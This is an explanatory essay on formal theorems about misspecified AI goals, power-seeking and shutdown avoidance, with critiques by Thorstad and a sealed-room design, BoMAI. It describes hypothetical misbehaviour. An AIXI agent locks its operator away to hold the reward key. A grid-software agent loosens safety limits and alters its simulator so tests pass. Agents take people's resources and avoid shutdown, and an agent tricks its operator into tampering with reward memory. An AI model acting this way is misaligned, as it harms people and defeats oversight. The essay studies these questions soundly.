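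Even when harm is defined, it can be hard to determine whether an action meets the definition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. This rules out a runtime check that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular agent in a particular laboratory.

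Harm can also mean that people lose the ability to act. Given a model of what people can do, one could choose a list of goals and count how many people could still achieve. The baseline would be the same count in a world that never had the agent. This is awkward to define in AIXI's formalism, because people are part of the environment's program and their choices have no separate variable. The nearest existing work concerns side effects. In 2017, for instance, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalising an agent for how far the likely states of the world differ from those in a world without it. Their penalty covers change of any kind, including change that people welcome.

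The definitions can disagree. Suppose AIXI locks its operator in a comfortable room and holds down the reward key.

| Definition of harm | What someone has to supply | Does the locked room count? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of true reward | A value for every outcome, and a baseline | If people value it below the baseline |
| Forbidden event | A test for each event, and a probability limit | If the list includes imprisonment |
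| Loss of ability to act | A model of people's options, a set of goals, and a baseline | Yes, even if the operator is content |

Most of the theorems about misspecified goals use a true reward, probably because it fits the mathematics of reward maximisation so easily.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early example. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world. True utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot maximises a proxy for true utility, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

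They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the service starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly towards the two attributes in the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. The robot stops with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a utility of 14.1.

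Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still lower a missing attribute to raise one that the proxy includes. They also prove that if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, true utility ends below any chosen level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough.

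The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proviso matters. In the recommender example, a service that started with a utility of 13 would gain from the same optimisation, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Neth also shows that the condition excludes every utility function with a lowest value. A true reward on a scale from 0 to 1 has a lowest value, so we cannot use the theorem to show that an agent does badly on such a scale. Proxies can still fail there, but proving it requires a different argument.

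Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold the missing attributes constant, or the human can keep revising the proxy and switch the robot off when necessary. The second works only if the robot doesn't obstruct the human, and whether AIXI would obstruct its operators is the question in dispute.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite world where a test guarantees that an agent's values match human values in all but a certain share of states. If people regard no state as perfect and the test tolerates even one wrong state, then some agent that passes will end in the worst state. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four settings. The agent agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. The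 theorem does not show that designers are likely to end up with such an agent.

### How much a proxy has to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to cover nearly all proxies at once. They ask how many bits of information about people's wishes a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

In the theorem's model, each policy leads to each outcome with some probability. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how the environment responds to every policy, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat r$. The model treats the true reward and the environment as random to represent what nobody knew beforehand, so the results concern averages over many possible cases.

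The definition of catastrophe uses two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The best average true reward that any such policy can achieve is the contemporary value $V_0$. An uninformed reward function is more dangerous, because a fully informed agent pursues it with all its ability. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network might make the world uninhabitable for people. The best average true reward from such a goal is the primordial value $\overline V$, and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.

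A catastrophe is an average true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which may lie anywhere from $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ up to $V_0$. Marklund and colleagues assume a wide gap between these two levels, which they support with examples but do not prove.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for keeping outages low and doing well in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

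### Theorem 1 in numbers

Write $b$ for the baseline term $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then, under conditions discussed below,

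$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy contains about what people want. If that number is smaller than the right side, the average result is a catastrophe.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The bracket is

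$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33$$

Dividing by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. If designers taught the proxy only by choosing between pairs of options, they would need at least 2.3 million choices, since each conveys at most one bit, which is a lot of work for one person but feasible for a company.

A simplified case from Marklund and colleagues shows why the bound is a product. Suppose outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and every outcome is either safe or worthless. The agent will be able to reach only one group, but nobody knows in advance which one. For an average of 0.5, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the proxy needs an average of 2.33 bits for each of the million groups, or 2.33 million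 bits in total.

The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Threshold | Baseline term | Highest attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.69 megabytes |
| 0.5 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.29 terabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | $10^{-18}$ | 291,000 terabytes |

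Raising the threshold hardly affects the bound, because with this baseline term the bracket cannot exceed 6.6 bits. The baseline term affects the bound only through its logarithm, so making the term ten billion times smaller multiplies the bound by about eight. Attainability affects the bound proportionally, so in practice the bound becomes prohibitive only if even the most attainable outcome is extraordinarily hard to achieve.

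For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The claim about proxies seems reasonable, since an outcome in their example is an entire future record of prompts, data and logs, and no agent could steer towards one exact record. The claim about terabytes needs more support. The bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, fewer than seven bits are enough to pick out a safe one, even if describing it in full takes terabytes. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion, and nothing in the example suggests a number that small.

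### What the theorem assumes

The most doubtful condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Under this condition, an agent that learns that people hate one future in which everybody starves has learned nothing about whether they would hate another. Real preferences have patterns, so they can be described more briefly. If every candidate for the true reward function could be written in 10,000 bits, 10,000 bits would be enough to convey the right one exactly, and no valid bound on the information needed could be higher. AIXI's own prior is based on the opposite assumption, that simple patterns are more likely.

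Theorem 2 relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into known groups, where the true reward is the same within each group and independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ becomes the attainability of a group, the chance that the agent could bring about at least one of its outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

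The size of the bound depends heavily on that argument. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If the outcomes in a group are attainable only together, the group's attainability is also one in a million, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. A broad group such as "futures in which everyone in the laboratory survives" looks much more like the second case, because a capable agent could almost always reach at least one such future. When the bound is low, the theorem gives no reason to think a short proxy would be dangerous, though it does not prove that one would be safe.

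The true reward also has to be independent of what the agent could attain. This requirement doesn't fit people well, because their wishes and their surroundings have shaped each other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an example in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. People evolved on Earth, so they want the oxygen it has.

The November paper also revises the definition of catastrophe. An early version of the March paper had measured catastrophe against a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal, and Marklund and colleagues now call such a definition problematic because it relies on facts about what that agent would be likely to achieve. They replace it with two other reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what they get from a random course of events that is unrelated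 to their wishes and has the shortest possible description. A performance $V$ is then catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In a small grid world calculated in full, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only to a tiny degree. A fuller example uses Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. The shortest descriptions in Python produce an empty world or random rubble, so the orthogonal value amounts to losing the city. It is possible to construct a language in which the shortest description produces the best possible city. The paper dismisses such languages as pathological, much as one would like to dismiss the universal machines that make AIXI dogmatic,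 and leaves open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states are rarely desirable.

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent's proxy is fixed before the agent learns about the environment, and that the agent then knows the environment perfectly. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could start with a poorer proxy if it kept learning what people want, whether from their feedback, their answers to its questions, or the world itself. They leave the conditions for this to future work.

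### Why weaker optimisation can help

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues show this for an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and shifts probability towards those with a high expected proxy reward. A parameter $\lambda$, the optimisation pressure, controls how far it shifts. Each policy's probability becomes proportional to

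$$e^{\lambda\times\text{expected proxy reward}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the policy that the proxy ranks highest.

Suppose there are a million ordinary policies and one extreme policy, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. Half of the ordinary policies have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. The other half have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The extreme policy has a true reward of 0 but gets a proxy reward of 10 by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

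| Optimisation pressure | Probability of the extreme policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.524 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.540 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.005 |

A little pressure helps because the proxy is accurate for ordinary policies, which make up nearly all policies. But raising the pressure from 1 to 2 ruins the result.

Theorem 3 generalizes part of this. However few bits designers can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only substantive requirement is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out. The proof uses a proxy that combines a faint copy of the true reward with random noise, and shows that the average true reward initially rises as pressure increases from zero. The theorem doesn't establish how much pressure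 is safe, and in the example the best setting in the table is uncomfortably close to disaster.

Cross and colleagues likewise favour designs that limit optimisation, such as an agent that chooses at random from the top few percent of actions. AIXI has no such limit, which corresponds to infinite optimisation pressure.

### Does AIXI meet the conditions?

AIXI has a fixed objective that depends on what happens, but it isn't fully informed, because it can stay wrong forever about actions it never tries. With a dogmatic prior that keeps its motors off, AIXI behaves like the robot lying on the floor, the safe case in Marklund and colleagues' model.

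A deeper difficulty is that AIXI's reward comes from the environment, while Theorem 1 is about a proxy that designers give the agent beforehand. There are two ways to translate AIXI into the model, and each violates a condition.

One translation counts the rewards as part of the outcome and takes their sum as the proxy. That sum is the same function whatever people want, so it contains zero bits about their wishes. The theorem still does not show that AIXI would act harmfully, because it requires the combinations of work and reward that AIXI can bring about to be independent of what people want. Here they depend on it, since operators who want parts sorted press the key when AIXI sorts them, and operators who want parts polished press it when AIXI polishes them.

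The gap between the two reference values is also in doubt under this translation. The sum of rewards is an uninformed reward function, so the primordial value is at least as high as the true reward that a fully informed agent would earn for people by maximising that sum. If operators reward good work and the agent does it, the primordial value is high and there may be no room for a threshold below $V_0$, but if the agent seizes the key and shuts people out, the primordial value may be low. One would have to know which of these happens before applying the theorem.

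The other translation leaves the rewards out of the outcome and treats the operators' way of giving them as the proxy. The proxy then depends on the wiring, the operators' habits and whether the key sticks, all of which belong to the environment. But the model requires the proxy and the environment to be independent conditional on the true reward. If the operators of two laboratories wanted the same thing but their keys were wired differently, their proxies would differ, so this condition fails as well.

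The model fits better if designers write a scoring program in advance, keep it out of the agent's reach and let the agent learn everything else about the world. AIXI's definition doesn't provide that separation, because any computer running the scoring program is part of the environment. Cohen and Hutter's argument about the camera starts from this fact and doesn't depend on people's wishes being complicated.

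## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about agents whose goal is to secure a reward signal, but an older claim covers almost any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would by default try to keep running, preserve their goals and gather resources. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to do all three, because destroying it, changing its goal or depriving it of steel would each mean fewer paperclips. In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the idea that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A proof of this thesis might let us predict that AIXI would compete with people even if we didn't know the details of how its operators reward it.

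### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into a finite number of regions. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. At each step their agent picks an action in every region and divides a pool of resources among the regions. More resources in a region make more actions available there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values only the final state of the universe, which it scores region by region:

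$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, and it chooses the plan with the highest total.

Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that it scores every state of the region the same. It acts there only to gain resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it replaces the resources it uses and yields extra, as building solar panels might. If the agent can fit a cheap lunch into its best plan, the combined plan is also optimal, but a plan that takes nothing from the region may be equally good. If the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

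A third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Let $u$ be the best result it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, $u'$ a result it can get with them, and $\Delta$ the difference between the best and worst scores it gives to the region itself. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

$$u'>u+\Delta$$

This holds because taking the resources gives at least $u'$ plus the region's worst score, while leaving them gives at most $u$ plus its best score. If the resources would raise the result elsewhere from 10 to 13, an agent with $\Delta=2$ takes them, but the theorem doesn't determine what an agent with $\Delta=5$ does.

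"Taking resources" here covers any action that yields a new resource, so putting one solar panel on a roof would satisfy the theorem, and so would buying steel from people at a fair price. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade whenever trade yielded more than force, but they expect force to yield more for a machine much more powerful than humanity. They also argue that the greater energy in space would not lead such a machine to leave Earth alone, since it could take both. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, so they think it implausible that taking Earth's resources would use up more than it yielded.

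Their toy example, the Bit Universe, comes closer to showing harm. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It maximizes the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101 and want it to stay that way, and the only other region reads 0000 and has weight 1. If the people's region has weight 0, the agent burns all four of its bits and turns the other region into 1111. If the people's region has weight 3, the agent burns three bits of the other region and turns the people's region into 1111. The pattern 0101 disappears in both cases. But the example assumes that people want something different from what the agent maximizes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares defend this assumption by saying that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's,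 but their theorems don't establish that.

AIXI resembles the indifferent agent. If its surroundings were divided into regions, it would intrinsically value only the region containing its reward signal. In this deterministic model, though, once the agent can guarantee itself the maximum reward, no risk to that reward remains, so the theorem that it must take more resources no longer applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also place their agent outside the universe, as Hutter does, and call this unsatisfactory. They add that no practical algorithm could have the near-omniscience they assume.

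### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, compare many goals at once. They work with Markov decision processes, in which the world is always in one of finitely many states, the agent can see which one, and the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. A goal is a reward function $R$ that gives each state a number. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

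$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$V^{*}_{R}$ is the value of the best policy for goal $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

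Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently, which is a single final state. The other keeps it on and lets it choose later among three other final states. If only the final state's reward matters and the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal with probability three-quarters.

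Discounting weakens the tendency, because the junction's own reward then matters too. With even draws between 0 and 1 and $n$ final states beyond the junction, staying on is optimal with probability

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac12+\gamma\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Final states beyond the junction | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
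| 9 | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| 99 | 74.5% | 94.1% | 99% |

These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed. Turner and colleagues avoid assuming a distribution by counting rearrangements of the rewards. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only 6 of them. In the general proof, if an assignment makes shutdown optimal, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another final state produces an assignment that makes staying on optimal. Different assignments remain different after the same swap, so those favouring shutdown can never be in the majority.

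The argument works whenever the options after one action include a renamed copy of the options after another, provided the agent cannot reach either set by a different route. "Most" reward functions then favour the larger set, in the sense that at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the smaller one. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, such agents avoid staying forever in any given state. Running into a ghost in Pac-Man leads only to the "game over" screen, while surviving gives access to thousands of other lasting outcomes, so most goals favour surviving. The same result applies to any single spot where a robot might idle. The result shows that shutdown is an unlikely final state for most goals, but not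 that the state an agent prefers would be bad for people.

Even in the model, an agent sometimes does better by choosing the option that gives it less power. In one example, an action leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final states. Another action leads to a place from which it can reach only two of the three, but more directly. The first place has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But in two cases out of three, the best final state is one of the two that both places can reach, and the agent does better to take the more direct route.

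### What the theorems count

"Three times in four" is the share of reward functions for which shutting down is not optimal. For an agent with a given reward function, shutting down either is optimal or isn't, and the other rearrangements have no effect on it. The share is a probability only if each rearrangement is equally likely to be chosen. If designers give shutdown the highest reward nine times in ten, nine in ten optimal agents shut down, however many other final states there are.

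Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that specifying one may be hard. Turner later complained, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that well-known AI researchers had argued about the subject in 2019 without seeing what the question was. He thought they should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective.

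*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the informal claim but argues that it may have little predictive use, because ranking options by power often requires substantive information about the agent's final goals. For example, a key to a bank and a key to a laboratory open different doors, so which one gives more power may depend on what the agent wants. The paper concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

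### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't need optimality. Let $\theta$ be an adjustable input to a decision procedure, such as the rewards it works with, and let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if rearranging any $\theta$ that favours $A$ can produce one that favours $B$. If there are $n$ separate ways to do this, and their results never coincide, then within every set of rearrangements

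$$\#\{\theta:\,B\text{ is likelier}\}\;\ge\;n\times\#\{\theta:\,A\text{ is likelier}\}$$

In the junction example, $A$ is shutdown, $B$ is the other three final states, and $n$ is 3. The result covers a simple learner that tries actions at random and then repeats the best one. It also covers a procedure that picks a final state by rolling a die, because most final states lie beyond the junction. So "seek" in the paper's title can describe something with no preferences. The theorem does not cover a procedure that chooses shutdown for every value of $\theta$.

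It matters a great deal whether changing $\theta$ redirects the agent's next action or its eventual outcome. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has five actions at the start. Suppose that every action except "down" is fatal. A procedure that takes the action with the highest immediate reward chooses a fatal action under at least four times as many settings of $\theta$ as lead it to choose "down", so it usually dies. A procedure that plans for a later outcome usually chooses "down", because almost every later outcome requires surviving.

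"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, an early game-playing system, couldn't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the rewards the paper considers, so rearranging those rewards couldn't send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later system that explores much better, can reach other rooms and could probably be steered to them.

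Turner's 2019 paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. The sequel lists cases where its theorem is no cause for concern, including an AI whose aims match people's. Turner has since said that the 2019 paper relies heavily on the mistake of treating reward as a trained agent's goal, and that its focus on optimal policies is misleading.

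### Why AIXI falls outside the count

Several parts of the argument fail for AIXI. The nearest thing AIXI has to a state is its entire history, which grows at every step. It can never return to a state or stay in one, so the result about staying in a single state forever doesn't apply. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they write that they don't see how to apply it to infinite, partially observed environments. AIXI's environments are of this kind.

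The tendency can even disappear, depending on which differences between histories the goals take into account. Suppose AIXI has two possible actions, ten steps left and a deterministic environment. Its formula still includes a choice of action at every step after a shutdown, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible histories, as many as if it had stayed on. If a goal gives each complete history an independent random score, shutdown is optimal half the time. If goals depend only on percepts, shutdown offers only one stream to score, all of it blank, while staying on may offer as many as 1,024.

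AIXI's goal is also fixed, so the only reward function left to rearrange is the one inside its environment. Each rearrangement gives a different candidate environment. Turner and colleagues' proof counts every rearrangement equally, which is very different from how AIXI's universal prior weights them. With a thousand states, specifying which two rewards to swap takes about 19 bits, so the swapped version of a simple rule may have only about one five-hundred-thousandth of the original's weight. Specifying an arbitrary rearrangement of all thousand rewards takes about 8,500 bits.

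Finally, an optimal agent in the theorems' model knows where every action leads. The paper describes a state where two actions out of $10^{10^{10}}$ lead to extra final states. This state has more power than a neighbouring state with fewer final states, but an agent that will probably never find those two actions is better off at the neighbour. Likewise, AIXI with a dogmatic prior that keeps its motors off stays still under most changes to the real rewards, much like the procedure that always chooses shutdown.

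### Thorstad's five challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems would support fears of a catastrophe only if they showed that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Showing that power would help with many goals isn't enough. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He raises five challenges to the claim that the theorems meet this requirement.

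One problem Thorstad identifies is premise shifting, which is proving a different claim from the one the argument needs. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour keeping options open, but only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In their sense of power, an agent that wants to save whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save whales. One reply is that a single theorem doesn't have to support the whole argument. If an agent has a dangerous goal for some other reason, a tendency to avoid shutdown removes the simplest safeguard. Anyone who replies this way shows why the theorem is relevant but largely concedes Thorstad's point, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

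The "wise fool" problem is that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. The natural answer is that an agent can understand a reason without being motivated by it. AIXI could predict every objection its operators would make, but these predictions would affect its choice only through expected reward. AIXI is therefore a wise fool by definition, and the problem is an objection only to applying the models to other kinds of agents.

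Thorstad also objects to the theorems' designer neutrality, meaning that they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. In the Bit Universe, he suggests, designers could simply give the human region a large weight. But in the example above, the human region had three times the other region's weight, and people still got 1111 instead of 0101. A large weight helps only if the agent also has the right description of what people want. The 2026 catastrophe theorem is about how much information such a description needs.

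The objection is stronger against Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on its own values, so rearranged values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. He doubts that a different upbringing could easily have made him prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the street. Showing that a machine could easily have had the rearranged values would require a model of its training, which the theorems don't include.

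He also draws on *Instrumental Convergence?* by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, which uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. By Thorstad's account, Gallow finds that such agents lean only towards keeping their options, keeping their present desires and leaving less to chance. Disempowering people might even remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

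Thorstad discusses threat durability, which concerns whether a simple fix would remove the danger. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 30 states and there are three final states elsewhere. By the same counting argument, about 91 percent of reward functions favour Dreamland, although only 25 percent favoured shutdown. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make most agents harmless by adding harmless states. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, then counting states was no reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown either.

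The best reply is to concede that states are the wrong thing to count. For goals about the outside world, one way of counting sheep is about as good as another, and an agent that stays on can bring about far more outcomes that differ in ways relevant to those goals. This seems right, but it is a substantive assumption about goals, and the theorems were appealing largely because they seemed to need no such assumption. AIXI would enter Dreamland only if it expected more reward there, however many states Dreamland had.

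Thorstad proposes fixes for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent as well. One is to multiply the value of each act by the estimated probability that people would judge it not to be morally catastrophic. Designers would then have to define that judgement so that the agent couldn't get a more favourable one by deceiving the judges.

His remaining challenge, amorality, is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would count against helping the old lady, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to rob her. A defender can answer that the models allow for moral agents. Their values are among the reward functions that Turner and colleagues count, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem doesn't imply that an agent will take people's resources if it cares enough about their region. The danger is then limited to agents that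 care too little about people, and someone still has to show that designers will build them. AIXI is such an agent unless its reward depends on how people fare and keeps depending on it whatever AIXI does.

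## What has been proved about safer versions of AIXI

Omohundro's claim is about what agents do by default, so designers can still look for exceptions. Since 2020 Michael Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors have designed modified reward maximisers and proved theorems about what each will not do. Depending on the design, the theorems show, without defining harm, that the agent ends up with no reason to influence anything outside a room, or that it avoids actions that would be new or that a trusted mentor would never take. Mentors also do most of the exploring, because unaided exploration can be lethal.

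### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI acts in episodes of limited length and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it prints text on a screen and a human operator types back a reply and a reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, giving zero reward for every remaining step.

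BoMAI therefore cannot affect the outside world until its rewards for the episode are fixed, so seizing a power station would come too late to earn it any reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence. Their design for the room puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. They think a large company could afford it.

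In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. The chance of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the chance of a mentor episode falls towards zero. In the long run BoMAI earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would.

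The weak point is that rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, which someone can change later. BoMAI might give weight to the hypothesis that its reward is the number the memory holds a week after the episode. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually alters the memory. As with the camera and box hypotheses, only the prior can separate this hypothesis from the intended one until somebody tampers with the memory.

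Cohen and colleagues therefore give BoMAI a prior that penalises memory use. Each candidate program has a limited work tape for use during episodes and an unlimited one for use between them. A program has to output an episode's rewards before the episode ends. If those rewards depend on later events in the outside world, the program must compute those events on the limited tape. A program whose rewards don't depend on such events can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it between episodes. Every extra cell on the limited tape multiplies a program's prior weight by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.01, a tampering hypothesis that needs ten extra cells starts out $10^{20}$ times less probable than an otherwise equal rival. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, so a hypothesis that improbable has no influence on what it does. In AIXI's mixture, even an improbable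 hypothesis can change the choice if enough reward is at stake.

In the analysis of BoMAI, a model is benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The safety theorem is that the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to models that are not benign approaches zero as the memory factor does. The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model.

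To test this assumption, they looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of small control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables describing the task. The width ranged from 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. The trend supports the assumption only weakly, because several of these networks choose actions without predicting the environment, and their widths also reflect their programmers' habits. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data of that kind.

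A harsher memory penalty makes BoMAI more likely to become benign, but it also lowers the weight of the true environment. If that environment needs 100 cells, a factor of 0.5 multiplies its weight by about $10^{-30}$, and a factor of 0.01 by $10^{-200}$. The proven limit on exploration grows as the weight falls, so a harsher penalty allows many more episodes under the mentor.

The guarantee holds only eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

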